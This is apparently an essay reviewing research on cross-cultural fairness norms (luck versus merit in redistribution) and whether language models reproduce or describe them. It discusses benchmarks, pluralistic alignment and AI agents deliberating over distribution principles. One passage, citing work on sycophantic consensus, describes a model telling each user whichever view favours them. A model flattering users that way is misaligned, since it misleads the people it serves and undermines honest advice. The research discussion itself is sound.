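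This study may use "libertarian" even more loosely than the earlier experiment did, so the shares of libertarians in the two studies might not be comparable. According to the review, the libertarian share is the proportion of people who accept inequality after a lottery. That may include spectators who moved a quarter of the money, who thought the lucky winner should keep most but not all of it. The earlier experiment left such people out of all three groups.

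The review suggests that the focus on merit in earlier research "may reflect a Western phenomenon rather than a global one". It is right to warn against treating Western results as universal, but Western and non-Western countries don't divide very neatly. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan are among the ten countries where performance had the largest effect, ahead of the United States, while Germany comes 33rd and Spain 39th. The 2025 paper likewise finds that the meritocratic view is most prevalent in the West, but that the other two views have substantial support in many countries.

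In *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the published study, Ingvild Almås associates the meritocratic view with democratic countries that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. Since these features tend to occur together, comparing countries can't easily show which of them matters. The direction of causation is also unclear. People who grow up where work is rewarded may come to believe it should be, or people who already believe this may vote for institutions that reward work.

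### What does it mean to accept luck in China and India?

Most people in China and India opposed taking money from the winner of a lottery, according to AlphaGalileo. They may think a fair lottery gives the winner a right to the prize, or they may not see the outcome as luck. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures see a meaning in everything that happens. A spectator who thinks fortune comes to those who deserve it could be a meritocrat and still leave the $6 with the winner, as a libertarian would.

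The pattern in China also extends to children. In Cappelen, Falch and colleagues (2025), *Acceptance of inequality between children*, adults in China and Norway could redistribute rewards between two children. Science Norway reports that the Chinese adults accepted almost as much inequality from luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while the Norwegians accepted practically none. Few people would blame a five-year-old for not planning for bad luck, so the Chinese results are unlikely to come from holding the loser responsible.

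Many Chinese spectators may also prefer not to interfere. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tested this with students at elite universities in China and France. The worldwide experiment always started with one worker holding all the money, so people who were reluctant to act and people who wanted extreme inequality made the same choice. They divided the money into 12 pieces and gave half of their spectators a starting split of 12 to 0 and the other half a split of 7 to 5. Someone who wants a very unequal result should move money to the winner when the split is 7 to 5, while someone who is reluctant to act should leave either split alone.

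The Chinese students left the starting split in place more often than the French students did in both cases. When Belguise and colleagues excluded everyone who left it in place, the remaining Chinese students distinguished clearly between luck and merit. When the starting split was 12 to 0, they also gave the loser about as much as the French did.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Libertarians who think any fair procedure makes its outcome fair would also leave both splits alone. Removing everyone who kept the starting split therefore removes these libertarians as well as people who were reluctant to change it, so those who remain are bound to look more meritocratic.

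Other details fit a reluctance to interfere better than they fit libertarian views. The Chinese students were more willing to change the 12 to 0 split than the 7 to 5 one, as if a result had to be unfair enough to outweigh their discomfort with interfering. A strict libertarian would have no reason to care how large the winner's lead was. Children of farmers and workers kept the starting split more often than children of managers and small-business owners. So did students who said they had tried to give the researchers what they wanted. Belguise and colleagues suggest that people who grew up with little say in public decisions are less inclined to make decisions about other people's money.

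Elite students are a small part of China's population, and the experiment didn't include India, where performance mattered even less. A more direct test would remove the starting split. Spectators would learn who won the lottery or worked better, and then enter an amount for each worker. If Chinese spectators still gave nearly everything to a lottery winner, reluctance to interfere couldn't explain it.

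## Can language models reproduce the fairness norms of other societies?

In the 60-country experiment, Egyptians cared a lot about whether a worker had won the extra money by luck or by performance, while Indians hardly distinguished between the two. A researcher could use three kinds of prompt to see whether a language model reproduces this contrast:

- "A lottery gave one of two workers $6. How would you divide it?" This tests the model's default norm.
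- "How would people in Egypt divide it, on average?" This tests whether the model can describe another society's norm.
- "You live in Egypt. How do you divide it?" This tests whether the model judges as a member of that society would.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who grew up in Cairo may divide money as most Egyptians do without knowing the national average, while a foreign economist may know the average but divide money differently.

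### The default answer

The best-known early claim about defaults comes from *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The paper put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). However, GPT was an outlier compared with all the human populations, so its answers weren't very close even to those from the United States and Uruguay.

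Later work has mostly confirmed the Western tilt. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks for the answers of a "typical person", models' answers fall in the Catholic European part of a standard map of world values. Naming a country moves the answers towards that country's, but not far enough.

It is less clear that the default matches any real Western population. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to rate everyday behaviour without naming a society. For three of the models, these ratings were closer to the model's own predictions for the United States than for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the ratings with people's survey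 answers, between 3 and 23 societies were closer than the United States.

### An inheritance in nine languages

The language of a prompt might change the default even if the prompt doesn't mention a society, since different people write in Danish and in Bengali. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this in nine languages with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The models read short stories and rated the main character's decision from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

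In one story, a parent dies without a will, leaving three adult children. The one who manages the estate secretly takes about half of it, reasoning that they did more of the caring in the parent's last years. The other two get about a quarter each.

Powdthavee was mainly interested in bribery, tax evasion and similar cases, where the right answer may depend on whether courts and officials do their jobs. The inheritance was one of nine control stories, and the paper gives no separate result for it. In the first of two studies, ratings of control stories on the same themes differed between languages by a standard deviation of 0.20 points, about the same as the 0.19 points for the other stories. Language explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in all the ratings. (That percentage makes the effect look even smaller than it is, because the total includes large differences between the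 stories themselves.)

In the second study, ratings differed more between languages for stories that left it unclear how well institutions worked than for the controls. But the main planned comparison, between these unclear stories and ones that explicitly described institutional failure, was not statistically significant.

These results don't settle whether language affects judgments about shares. Powdthavee cites earlier work, including a study of distributive justice by Jang and colleagues, in which changing the language sometimes completely reversed a model's preference. The inheritance story also combines a claim based on work with an act of deception. A model might rate the decision unacceptable in every language because the sibling hid it, even if the model would give a carer more in some languages than in others.

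The story isn't an ideal control either. How much care children provide depends partly on what the state provides for old people, which differs a lot between Denmark and Bangladesh. A better test would let all three siblings know the amounts, change only who did the caring, and ask the model to divide the estate. If caring raised a sibling's share by 15 percentage points in Bengali and 5 in Danish, the prompt language would be changing the model's sensitivity to entitlement.

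### Describing norms in ninety societies

Early evidence on whether models can describe other societies' norms was discouraging. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) found that English-language models captured the moral norms of rich Western countries more accurately than those of other countries. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), GPT models estimated six values of the average person in 48 countries and, overall, captured the differences between countries poorly. The values included equality and proportionality, which are the closest to questions about shares. A conference summary of this work, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), singles out the Middle East as a region the models stereotype inaccurately. Models may therefore also be poor at predicting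 the effect of merit in countries such as Egypt and Jordan, where that effect is large.

The study by Eriksson and colleagues is larger and uses newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing or flirting, are in each of ten situations. The models estimated each society's average ratings on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

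The models could go wrong in two ways. They could make societies too similar, or they could be wrong about which societies are stricter. They did both:

| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread | Average correlation with measured differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

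The two errors compound. For a behaviour with exactly Gemini's average figures, if one society's human rating were a full point higher than another's, Gemini's estimate for that society would be only about 0.16 points higher on average (0.47 × 0.33).

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, models may know little about how societies divide things, since that is rarely vulgar and people would write about it less explicitly.

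Prompting in the local language helped a little. The models' answers varied less between societies than people's answers did, and in a subset of 16 societies, local-language prompts closed between 22 and 69 percent of that gap, depending on the model. But in a further comparison of four societies, the added variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

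Some of the error may come from the survey, which used convenience samples. In the average society, 70 percent of respondents were students. But the survey's measures of three broader values correlated between 0.73 and 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so it seems to pick up real differences between countries.

### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had a language model attempt the third task, judging as members of a society would. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They created "synthetic cultural agents" for the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. A program searched Google for each group's characteristics, and GPT-4 wrote a profile from the most relevant passages. GPT-3.5 then read the profile and answered as a representative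 member of the group.

In the ultimatum game, the agent had $10 as proposer and said yes or no to offering each whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. As responder, it said yes or no to receiving each amount. The researchers repeated every question 100 times. They conclude that where human data exist, the agents' behaviour "qualitatively" resembles that of real people.

The paper's appendix doesn't support this very well. The table below compares its counts with the field results from the previous section. The model's average offer weights each amount by the number of times the agent agreed to offer it.

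| Society | People's average offer | Average offer the model agreed to | Offers people refused | Offers of 10 to 30% the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0% | 73% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 4% | 72% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0% | 68% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 5% | 54% |

The human averages span 22 points, while the model's span about 4. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of these five groups, but the synthetic Machiguenga offered slightly more than the synthetic Aché. Real Aché and Tsimane players never refused an offer, while their synthetic counterparts refused about 40 percent of equal splits.

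One similarity does hold up. The Hadza agent refused low offers more often than the Machiguenga agent, as in the field. The paper also reports that the Hadza agent refused them significantly more often than the Tsimane agent, but its own table gives a p-value of 0.2 for that comparison. (The paper also seems to have swapped two of its human benchmarks. It gives the Orma an average of 31 percent in the ultimatum game and 40 to 50 percent in the dictator game, whereas the field researchers reported 44 and 31 percent.)

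The dictator game is even harder to interpret. González Bonorino and colleagues point out that the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents agreed to give nothing in 20 and 21 of 100 runs, compared with 3 for the Aché agent, a pattern that would fit societies where families mostly support themselves. But the agents rejected about 97 percent of all splits, and the Aché agent never accepted an equal one. A real dictator has to divide the money, so the question most likely confused the model. The paper describes the Yanomami agent as the closest to pure self-interest, yet that agent agreed to keep everything only once in 100 runs.

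González Bonorino and colleagues say the agents' refusal rates might be high because the societies have become more involved in markets since the fieldwork. That is possible, but if this explanation is allowed, hardly any mismatch could count against the method.

The researchers report comparable results from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but all of these models are old, and a current one would probably at least interpret the dictator question correctly. Even if its answers matched the human results better, they might be copied from them, because the web searches didn't exclude articles about the original experiments, and those articles may also have been in the models' training data. An agent that offers 26 percent as a Machiguenga farmer might be repeating the published average. No human results exist for the Yanomami, so nobody can check that agent. González Bonorino and colleagues propose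 running the agents before doing the fieldwork, which would be a much better test.

As with the original games, even a perfect match would concern only levels of sharing. (The instructions call the $10 "a day's worth of work" but don't say that anyone worked for it.)

More recent work suggests that errors can be hard for outsiders to notice. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that lets researchers test a study on simulated participants. One user, who studies women and household workers in India, found that the simulated participants described real practices, but from a related labour arrangement. A researcher without her knowledge would probably have believed them.

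### Predicting the effect of merit in each country

The 60-country experiment allows a stronger test. A researcher could have a model predict the average inequality that people in each country left in place in the Luck and Merit treatments, then compare the predicted difference between the two treatments with the measured one.

Predicting how much performance affects the inequality a country accepts is harder than predicting how much inequality it accepts overall. A model that had learned only that some countries are more egalitarian than others would go wrong on China and Bangladesh, where performance has a similarly small effect but the levels of accepted inequality are far apart. A rule that Westerners reward merit and others don't would wrongly predict a larger effect in Germany than in Egypt.

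As with everyday norms, the predictions should get two scores, one for spread and one for pattern. Here are invented results for two models:

| Country | Measured effect of merit (points) | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 16 | 40 |

Both models get the overall average of 20 exactly right. Model A also ranks the countries correctly, but the differences it predicts between them are only a fifth of their real size. Model B predicts differences of the right size but ranks the countries in reverse order. The results from Eriksson and colleagues suggest that current models would make both kinds of error.

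Researchers should describe the experiment in the prompt, including its three options and its 2018 date, and put the two treatments in separate conversations. They shouldn't ask whether Egyptians think inequality is fair, because the answer also depends on where Egyptians think inequality comes from. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide believe luck plays a greater role than merit in producing inequality.

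The model should also have to beat a simple formula that uses only income per person, since richer countries tend to have more meritocrats. A model that did no better than the formula might be relying only on how rich each country is.

Here too, a model might score well through recall, because slides with the country rankings have been online since 2020. Researchers could reduce this risk by changing the task, for example to one about sharing a harvest, and recording the models' predictions before anyone collects the human answers. They could also run the test twice, once asking what Egyptians would do and once asking the model to answer as an Egyptian, to see whether it describes a norm better than it applies it.

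### Matching a country's spread of views

A model could pass this test and still misrepresent the people in every country. An average is one number, and many different mixtures of opinion produce it. Suppose that a country is 30 percent egalitarian, 40 percent meritocratic and 30 percent libertarian. Leaving everything with the winner gives a Gini index of 1, moving a quarter of the money gives 0.5, and equalising gives 0. Here are the country's choices and those of a model in repeated runs:

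| | Leave everything | Move a quarter | Equalise | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, luck | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Model, luck | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.3 |
| People, merit | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Model, merit | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.7 |

The model matches both averages, and therefore the effect of merit (0.4). But its most common answer is a compromise that nobody in the country chose. It never leaves everything with a lottery winner, as the libertarians do, and never divides equally when performance decided the outcome, as the egalitarians do. In each treatment, 60 percent of its answers would have to change to match people's answers.

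Averages are also easier to reproduce because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that makes libertarians too generous and egalitarians too harsh can still get the average right. A prompt that asks for a "representative" member of a society, like the one used for the synthetic agents, pushes the model towards a single typical answer. Since people in the same society often disagree, a typical answer leaves out much of the variation.

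Researchers can ask the model directly how many of 100 Norwegians would choose each option. They can also test whether it predicts which groups hold which views. Almås and colleagues report that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country, so a model should predict that merit affects rich Norwegians' choices more than poor Norwegians' choices.

Another approach, proposed in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, is to create synthetic populations whose values follow the distribution measured in surveys, rather than rely on what a model associates with a country's name. To match Norway's fairness views, a researcher could tell the model to be an egalitarian in 36 percent of runs, a meritocrat in 43 percent, and so on. The model would then reproduce the Norwegian spread because the researcher had supplied it. To learn anything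 new, the researcher would have to use the same population to predict something else, such as how many Norwegians still equalise when moving the money destroys half of it.

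## Whose norms should a model be measured against?

A model that reproduced Norwegians' choices perfectly would be good at predicting what Norwegians think, but that wouldn't show that it should divide money the way they do, even in Norway. Suppose an American charity uses a model to divide grants among households in western Kenya. Researchers could compare the model's answers with the judgments of people worldwide, of Americans, of Kenyans, or of the households themselves. They could also compare the answers with the charity's own rules or a principle of justice, or publish which factors affect the model's answers and let the charity decide whether that is acceptable.

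In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to work out how people who disagree about values could choose principles fairly, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

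### The world, a country or the people affected

With a worldwide benchmark, nobody's judgment counts for more because of where they live, but the result depends on how the judgments are averaged. More than a third of the world's people live in China and India, where it hardly mattered in the 60-country experiment whether performance or luck had decided the payments. Weighting people equally would almost certainly show a smaller effect of merit than weighting countries equally.

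A model's default answers can't replace a worldwide survey. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model trained on the writing of many people might offer a "view from everywhere", but also points out that the training text isn't a democratic sample, because rich, literate and well-connected populations produce and preserve more of it.

Gabriel looks for principles that people from different traditions could each endorse for their own reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", and considers human rights a promising source. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions about who should get how much. Rights to food, shelter and health care would support claims based on need, but fewer people accept them. Neither kind of right settles how much more Ann should get for typing more letters.

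If a model is measured against the norms of the society where the allocation takes place, that society's members live under principles they endorse themselves. Gabriel notes that Americans already judge parole algorithms by the notions of fairness behind their own justice system. He gives three reasons why local norms can't be the whole answer. A society may widely support a practice that oppresses some of its members, groups with decent but different principles can still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to split into national versions.

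The charity has a further problem because its money comes from one society and goes to another. In Jakiela's experiment, American students gave far more to a partner who had earned the money than to one who had won it, while Kenyan villagers hardly distinguished between the two. Whether a household's work counts could therefore depend on which society's norms apply.

The households have the most at stake, and they probably know best who is short of food. Neuman argues that affected people must be able to correct and contest how a model represents them, and that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. But having a stake biases people's judgment, which is why Konow prefers spectators. People's stated wishes can also understate their needs. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little all their lives may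 come to expect little, so a model that followed stated wishes could give the poorest the least.

One remedy is to have people choose the rules from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The result then depends on how they choose under uncertainty. Someone with an equal chance of being Jones or Smith in the grapefruit problem would get an average of 900 milligrams of vitamin if Jones gets all 12 grapefruit, and 800 if he gets 8. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil would maximise the expected benefit, which means giving Jones all 12. A follower of Rawls would give him 8, which guarantees 800 milligrams.

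Human judgments don't settle whose norms a model should be measured against. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people decide differently behind a veil of ignorance than they do as outside observers. Choices made behind the veil may reflect how people feel about risk rather than what they think is fair.

### Rules and principles

For many real allocations, the natural benchmark is the institution's own policy, because claimants can read the rules in advance and appeal if staff break them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) takes an organisation's policy as the target. It reports that, in one domain, models with about equally accurate outputs differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's way of deciding.

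A food bank's policy might give more to larger households, while its model gives more to poorer ones. If larger households are usually poorer, the model will mostly agree with the policy. To detect the difference, a test would need to compare a small, poor household with a large, well-off one.

Rules can also be unjust, and a model's agreement with a policy is no evidence that the policy is good. Rules don't cover every case either. A transplant service that ranked patients by urgency would still have to choose between two equally urgent patients.

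A philosophical principle can justify condemning a bad policy or a popular prejudice, and it gives claimants reasons they can examine. But Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. When people compare models' answers to produce training data, the principles often conflict or favour neither answer. For example, "Reward people for what they have earned" does not settle whether Ann has earned an inheritance that her mother worked for.

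### A split that nobody wants

A researcher who has settled on a population still has to turn its answers into a target. Imagine that a lottery winner has $100 and a loser has nothing. Half of the population would split the money 50/50 and half would leave it at 100/0. The mean is 75/25, a split that nobody endorses, yet some ways of scoring would reward a model for choosing it:

| Winner's share in the model's answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | People who agree |
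|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 50% |
| 75 | 625 | 25 | 0% |
| 100 | 1,250 | 25 | 50% |

Squared error is lowest for 75, which nobody answered, and absolute error is the same for 50, 75 and 100. The median isn't much better, since it is also 75 here and would jump to 50 or 100 if one person changed their mind.

Real populations aren't divided this neatly, but in the Luck treatment run by Almås and colleagues, the average American answer also fell between an equal split and leaving everything with the winner, in a range that only about one in six Americans chose.

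A compromise can still be a reasonable way to end a dispute. Two spectators might both accept 75/25 as a settlement, even though neither thinks the winner should have exactly $75. But the mean doesn't show whether people would accept it, so researchers would have to ask them. And some goods, such as a kidney, can't be split.

A model could instead match the whole spread of opinion by answering 50/50 in half of its runs and 100/0 in the other half. That would be ideal for simulating a survey. In a benefits office, however, two people with identical claims could get different amounts because of randomness in the model's text generation.

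A model can match the overall spread of people's answers perfectly and still make large errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall 50 percent right but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

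Taking the majority view can fail when there are more than two options. Say that Ann worked hardest for a prize, Ben needs it most, and Clara is the least to blame for being poor. Three spectators who weigh these facts differently rank the claimants as follows:

| Spectator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | Ben | Clara |
| Second | Ben | Clara | Ann |
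| Third | Clara | Ann | Ben |

Suppose three people are choosing who should get a prize. Two of them prefer Ann to Ben, two prefer Ben to Clara, and two prefer Clara to Ann, so whoever gets the prize, a majority would rather give it to someone else. Gabriel cites results like this, which go back to Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, as an obstacle to choosing values by adding up opinions. Schokkaert and Tarroux likewise warn against simply taking the average, median or majority answer, because it is unclear when these give socially desirable results.

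### Do popular judgments carry moral weight?

All of this assumes that a population's judgments are worth following. The political philosopher David Miller goes further. He thinks popular beliefs about justice, once a theorist has made them consistent, are part of what makes something just. In his theory, need is the right principle within families and other close communities, desert in markets, and equality among fellow citizens. A model that followed this theory would respond to need when dividing a family's savings and to work when dividing a company's bonuses.

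*Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018) is a debate with David Miller about this approach. Miller asks what justifies a philosopher in reaching a conclusion far from what ordinary people believe. Philosophers who rely on their own intuitions contradict one another, and they are politically much more liberal than the public. They may also adjust their intuitions to fit their theories. He suspects this is why so few of them give desert the importance the public does.

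Large majorities have sometimes supported practices as bad as slavery, and it's hard to explain why they were wrong if public opinion helps determine what is just. David Miller's answer is to look for people's fundamental principles and use these to correct their judgments about particular cases.

Alice Baderin doubts that people's principles are more fundamental than their judgments about particular cases. In a British study, people objected to inheritance tax because it takes money from those who worked hard for it. When someone pointed out that the heirs hadn't worked for the money, the objectors looked for another reason to oppose the tax, for instance that the family as a whole deserved the money. Their opposition to the tax seems more basic than the principle they gave for it.

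She also borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. People have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be right. Similarly, if public opinion determines what is just, it isn't clear why anyone should correct that opinion.

The economists Wulf Gaertner and Schokkaert make a weaker claim in *Empirical Social Choice*: anyone who wants to apply a theory of justice in the real world needs empirical insight. A whole theory is too complicated to put to the public, so they consider asking people about its separate building blocks, or axioms, in a chapter also called *Empirical social choice*.

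One such axiom is that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one makes a distribution better. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that many people reject it, most often when the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind everyone else. They agree that majority support doesn't make a view right, but think theorists should respond to results like this by checking whether they have missed something. Theorists' intuitions may be biased too, particularly those of highly educated professors with high incomes.

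In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) criticise research that treats a model's agreement with people as a sign of moral soundness, because what people judge doesn't establish what they ought to judge. Neuman makes the same point with the example of a popular policy that discriminates.

This is a good objection to treating every disagreement with people as a model's mistake. But human answers are still worth collecting, because when a model and people disagree, either could be wrong, and researchers should find out why they differ.

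Sometimes groups give different answers because they hold different beliefs about the facts. In surveys from the 1990s, East Germans appeared to want more redistribution than West Germans. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite an analysis by Kuhn, which found that the two groups wanted about the same level of inequality, but the East Germans thought actual wages were more unequal. A model that copied the East Germans' answers would copy their estimate of wage inequality as well as their norm.

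### When the public blames the patient

The choice of benchmark matters a lot when people may have caused their own illness or poverty. When choosing which patient should get a kidney, two-thirds of people chose the one without a harmful habit, while models mostly decided at random. Models did, however, give less money to people who had caused their own need. The models therefore failed with kidneys and probably passed with money if the standard is what people do, but mostly passed with kidneys and failed with money if the standard is treating people in equal need equally.

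There is some reason not to copy people here. They blamed patients who couldn't have known the risk almost as much as patients who knew it. Yet many of them would presumably accept the general principle that unavoidable ignorance is an excuse. David Miller could use that principle to correct their judgment about the kidney. But Baderin's evidence suggests that the urge to blame might be more basic than the principle, as with inheritance tax. In that case, Miller's method gives no clear answer.

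The other benchmarks conflict too. A transplant service might count past drinking only if it made the operation less likely to succeed. A model that copied the public would then break the service's rules by still counting the drinking when two patients had the same prospects. Among the philosophical views, an egalitarian would ignore the drinking, while a meritocrat would first have to decide how much choice an addicted person has. The people affected include patients who drank and patients who didn't, and their interests differ.

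The form of the question can also distort what people appear to want. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that one person can hold conflicting priorities, and that a forced choice between two options hides the conflict. In the kidney study, about 29 percent of people preferred to decide at random. If the only options had been Patient A and Patient B, these people would have had to pick one and would have looked as decisive as everyone else. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

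People can care about the overall pattern of decisions as well as each individual choice. Someone might give one kidney to the patient who never drank, but object to a rule under which none of the next 100 kidneys went to anyone who had. Asking about one pair of patients at a time can miss this objection, however many pairs there are. The two-thirds majority is therefore weak support for a model that always puts drinkers last.

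### What people want from a model

People may not want a model to follow the norms they follow themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated every way of splitting £10 in the dictator game, from giving nothing to giving it all. Half were told that a person chose the split, and the rest that the person had delegated the choice to a language model.

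The participants could earn a bonus by guessing the most common answer, so their ratings measure what they believe the shared norm is. The scale runs from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. The table shows how the ratings changed when a model replaced the person making the split or offer:

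| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Rating of making this split (dictator game) | Rating of refusing this offer (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

An equal split got the highest rating in the dictator game whether a person or a model decided. But participants rated the model lower than the person for eight of the 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving £7. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want models to be ungenerous when the other player has no say. That may partly explain the lower ratings, but the gap was twice as large for an equal split as for giving nothing. Some participants may have disliked the idea of leaving the decision to a machine. The gaps were also small, at most about a third of the distance between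 neighbouring answers on the rating scale.

In the ultimatum game, participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half from a model than from a person. They may have felt that a model shouldn't give away too much of the money of the person it represents. For offers of half or less, there was no significant difference between the two. In a third condition, the model was the responder, and participants found its refusals about as appropriate as a person's.

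These results concern how much is given. Nobody in the experiments had earned the money, needed it or caused their own loss, so the results don't show whether people want a model to track these factors as closely as people do. To test this with the same method, participants could rate how appropriate it is for a person, or for a model, to let Ann keep $80 out of $100, both when she earned the money and when she won it. If the two ratings differed more for a model than for a person, people would want a model to be more sensitive to entitlement than a person is. The model should be a spectator, rather than acting for one of the players as the models in these experiments did.

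### Making room for more than one answer

Researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to make models represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims. An "Overton" model presents the range of views people hold, a "steerable" model adopts the perspective someone specifies, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a population does.

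The best aim for a model depends on how it will be used. Someone who asks for advice on dividing an estate may want to hear the range of views. A charity needs a model it can steer to follow its policy, and a researcher simulating a survey needs the right distribution of answers.

Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by aim and population, some of them more than once. They counted 18 entries for the distributional aim, 16 for the steerable aim and 4 for the Overton aim. None of the Overton entries dealt with a particular country or subgroup. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adds that many papers measure how far models are from human values, but few try to make the distribution of a model's answers match people's.

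A model can also express many views across its users while showing each user only their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models' tendency to agree with users can undo pluralism within a single conversation. If a model tells Ann that she should keep everything and tells Ben that he should get half, it has expressed both views, but Ann and Ben have each heard only the one that favors them.

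Some developers publish principles for their models to follow. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of such principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that when principles such as "respect privacy" conflict, current methods leave too much unexamined discretion to annotators, who decide which of a model's answers is better. An instruction to "be fair" would also leave too much to their discretion, because people who split a lottery prize equally and people who leave it with the winner both think they are being fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends choosing principles through a fair process of public deliberation, and accepts that they may vary with local customs and the practice in question.

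Anthropic has also compared its models with national opinion, using 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys. Deck and colleagues interpret this comparison as setting a target, which would imply that a model prompted in Russian should adopt a Russian moral perspective. But measuring how closely a model matches a country's opinions doesn't commit a developer to making it match them. If matching did become the target, a claimant's share could depend on the language of the application form.

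### Letting AI agents deliberate

If no existing set of opinions is a good target, groups could try to agree on a principle through discussion. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students try this in a well-known experiment. Each student would be randomly assigned to one of five income classes, which determined their pay. Before the students knew their classes, each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. If they couldn't, a random draw decided their pay.

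Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33 groups of AI agents that played university students and spoke in turn. In further runs, they varied the models' country of origin and the language of the agents' descriptions:

| Principle the group agreed on | People | AI agents | Chinese models | US models | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average income with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
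| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average income with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| None, because the group failed to agree | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Number of groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

People and AI agents both favoured a high average income with a guaranteed minimum. The AI groups failed to agree in 9.1 percent of cases and the human groups in 20.6 percent, but with so few groups this difference could easily be chance. The effects of model origin and language are harder to attribute to chance. Groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's principle of maximising the income of the worst-off almost as often as the most popular principle, and nearly half of the Spanish-language groups reached no agreement.

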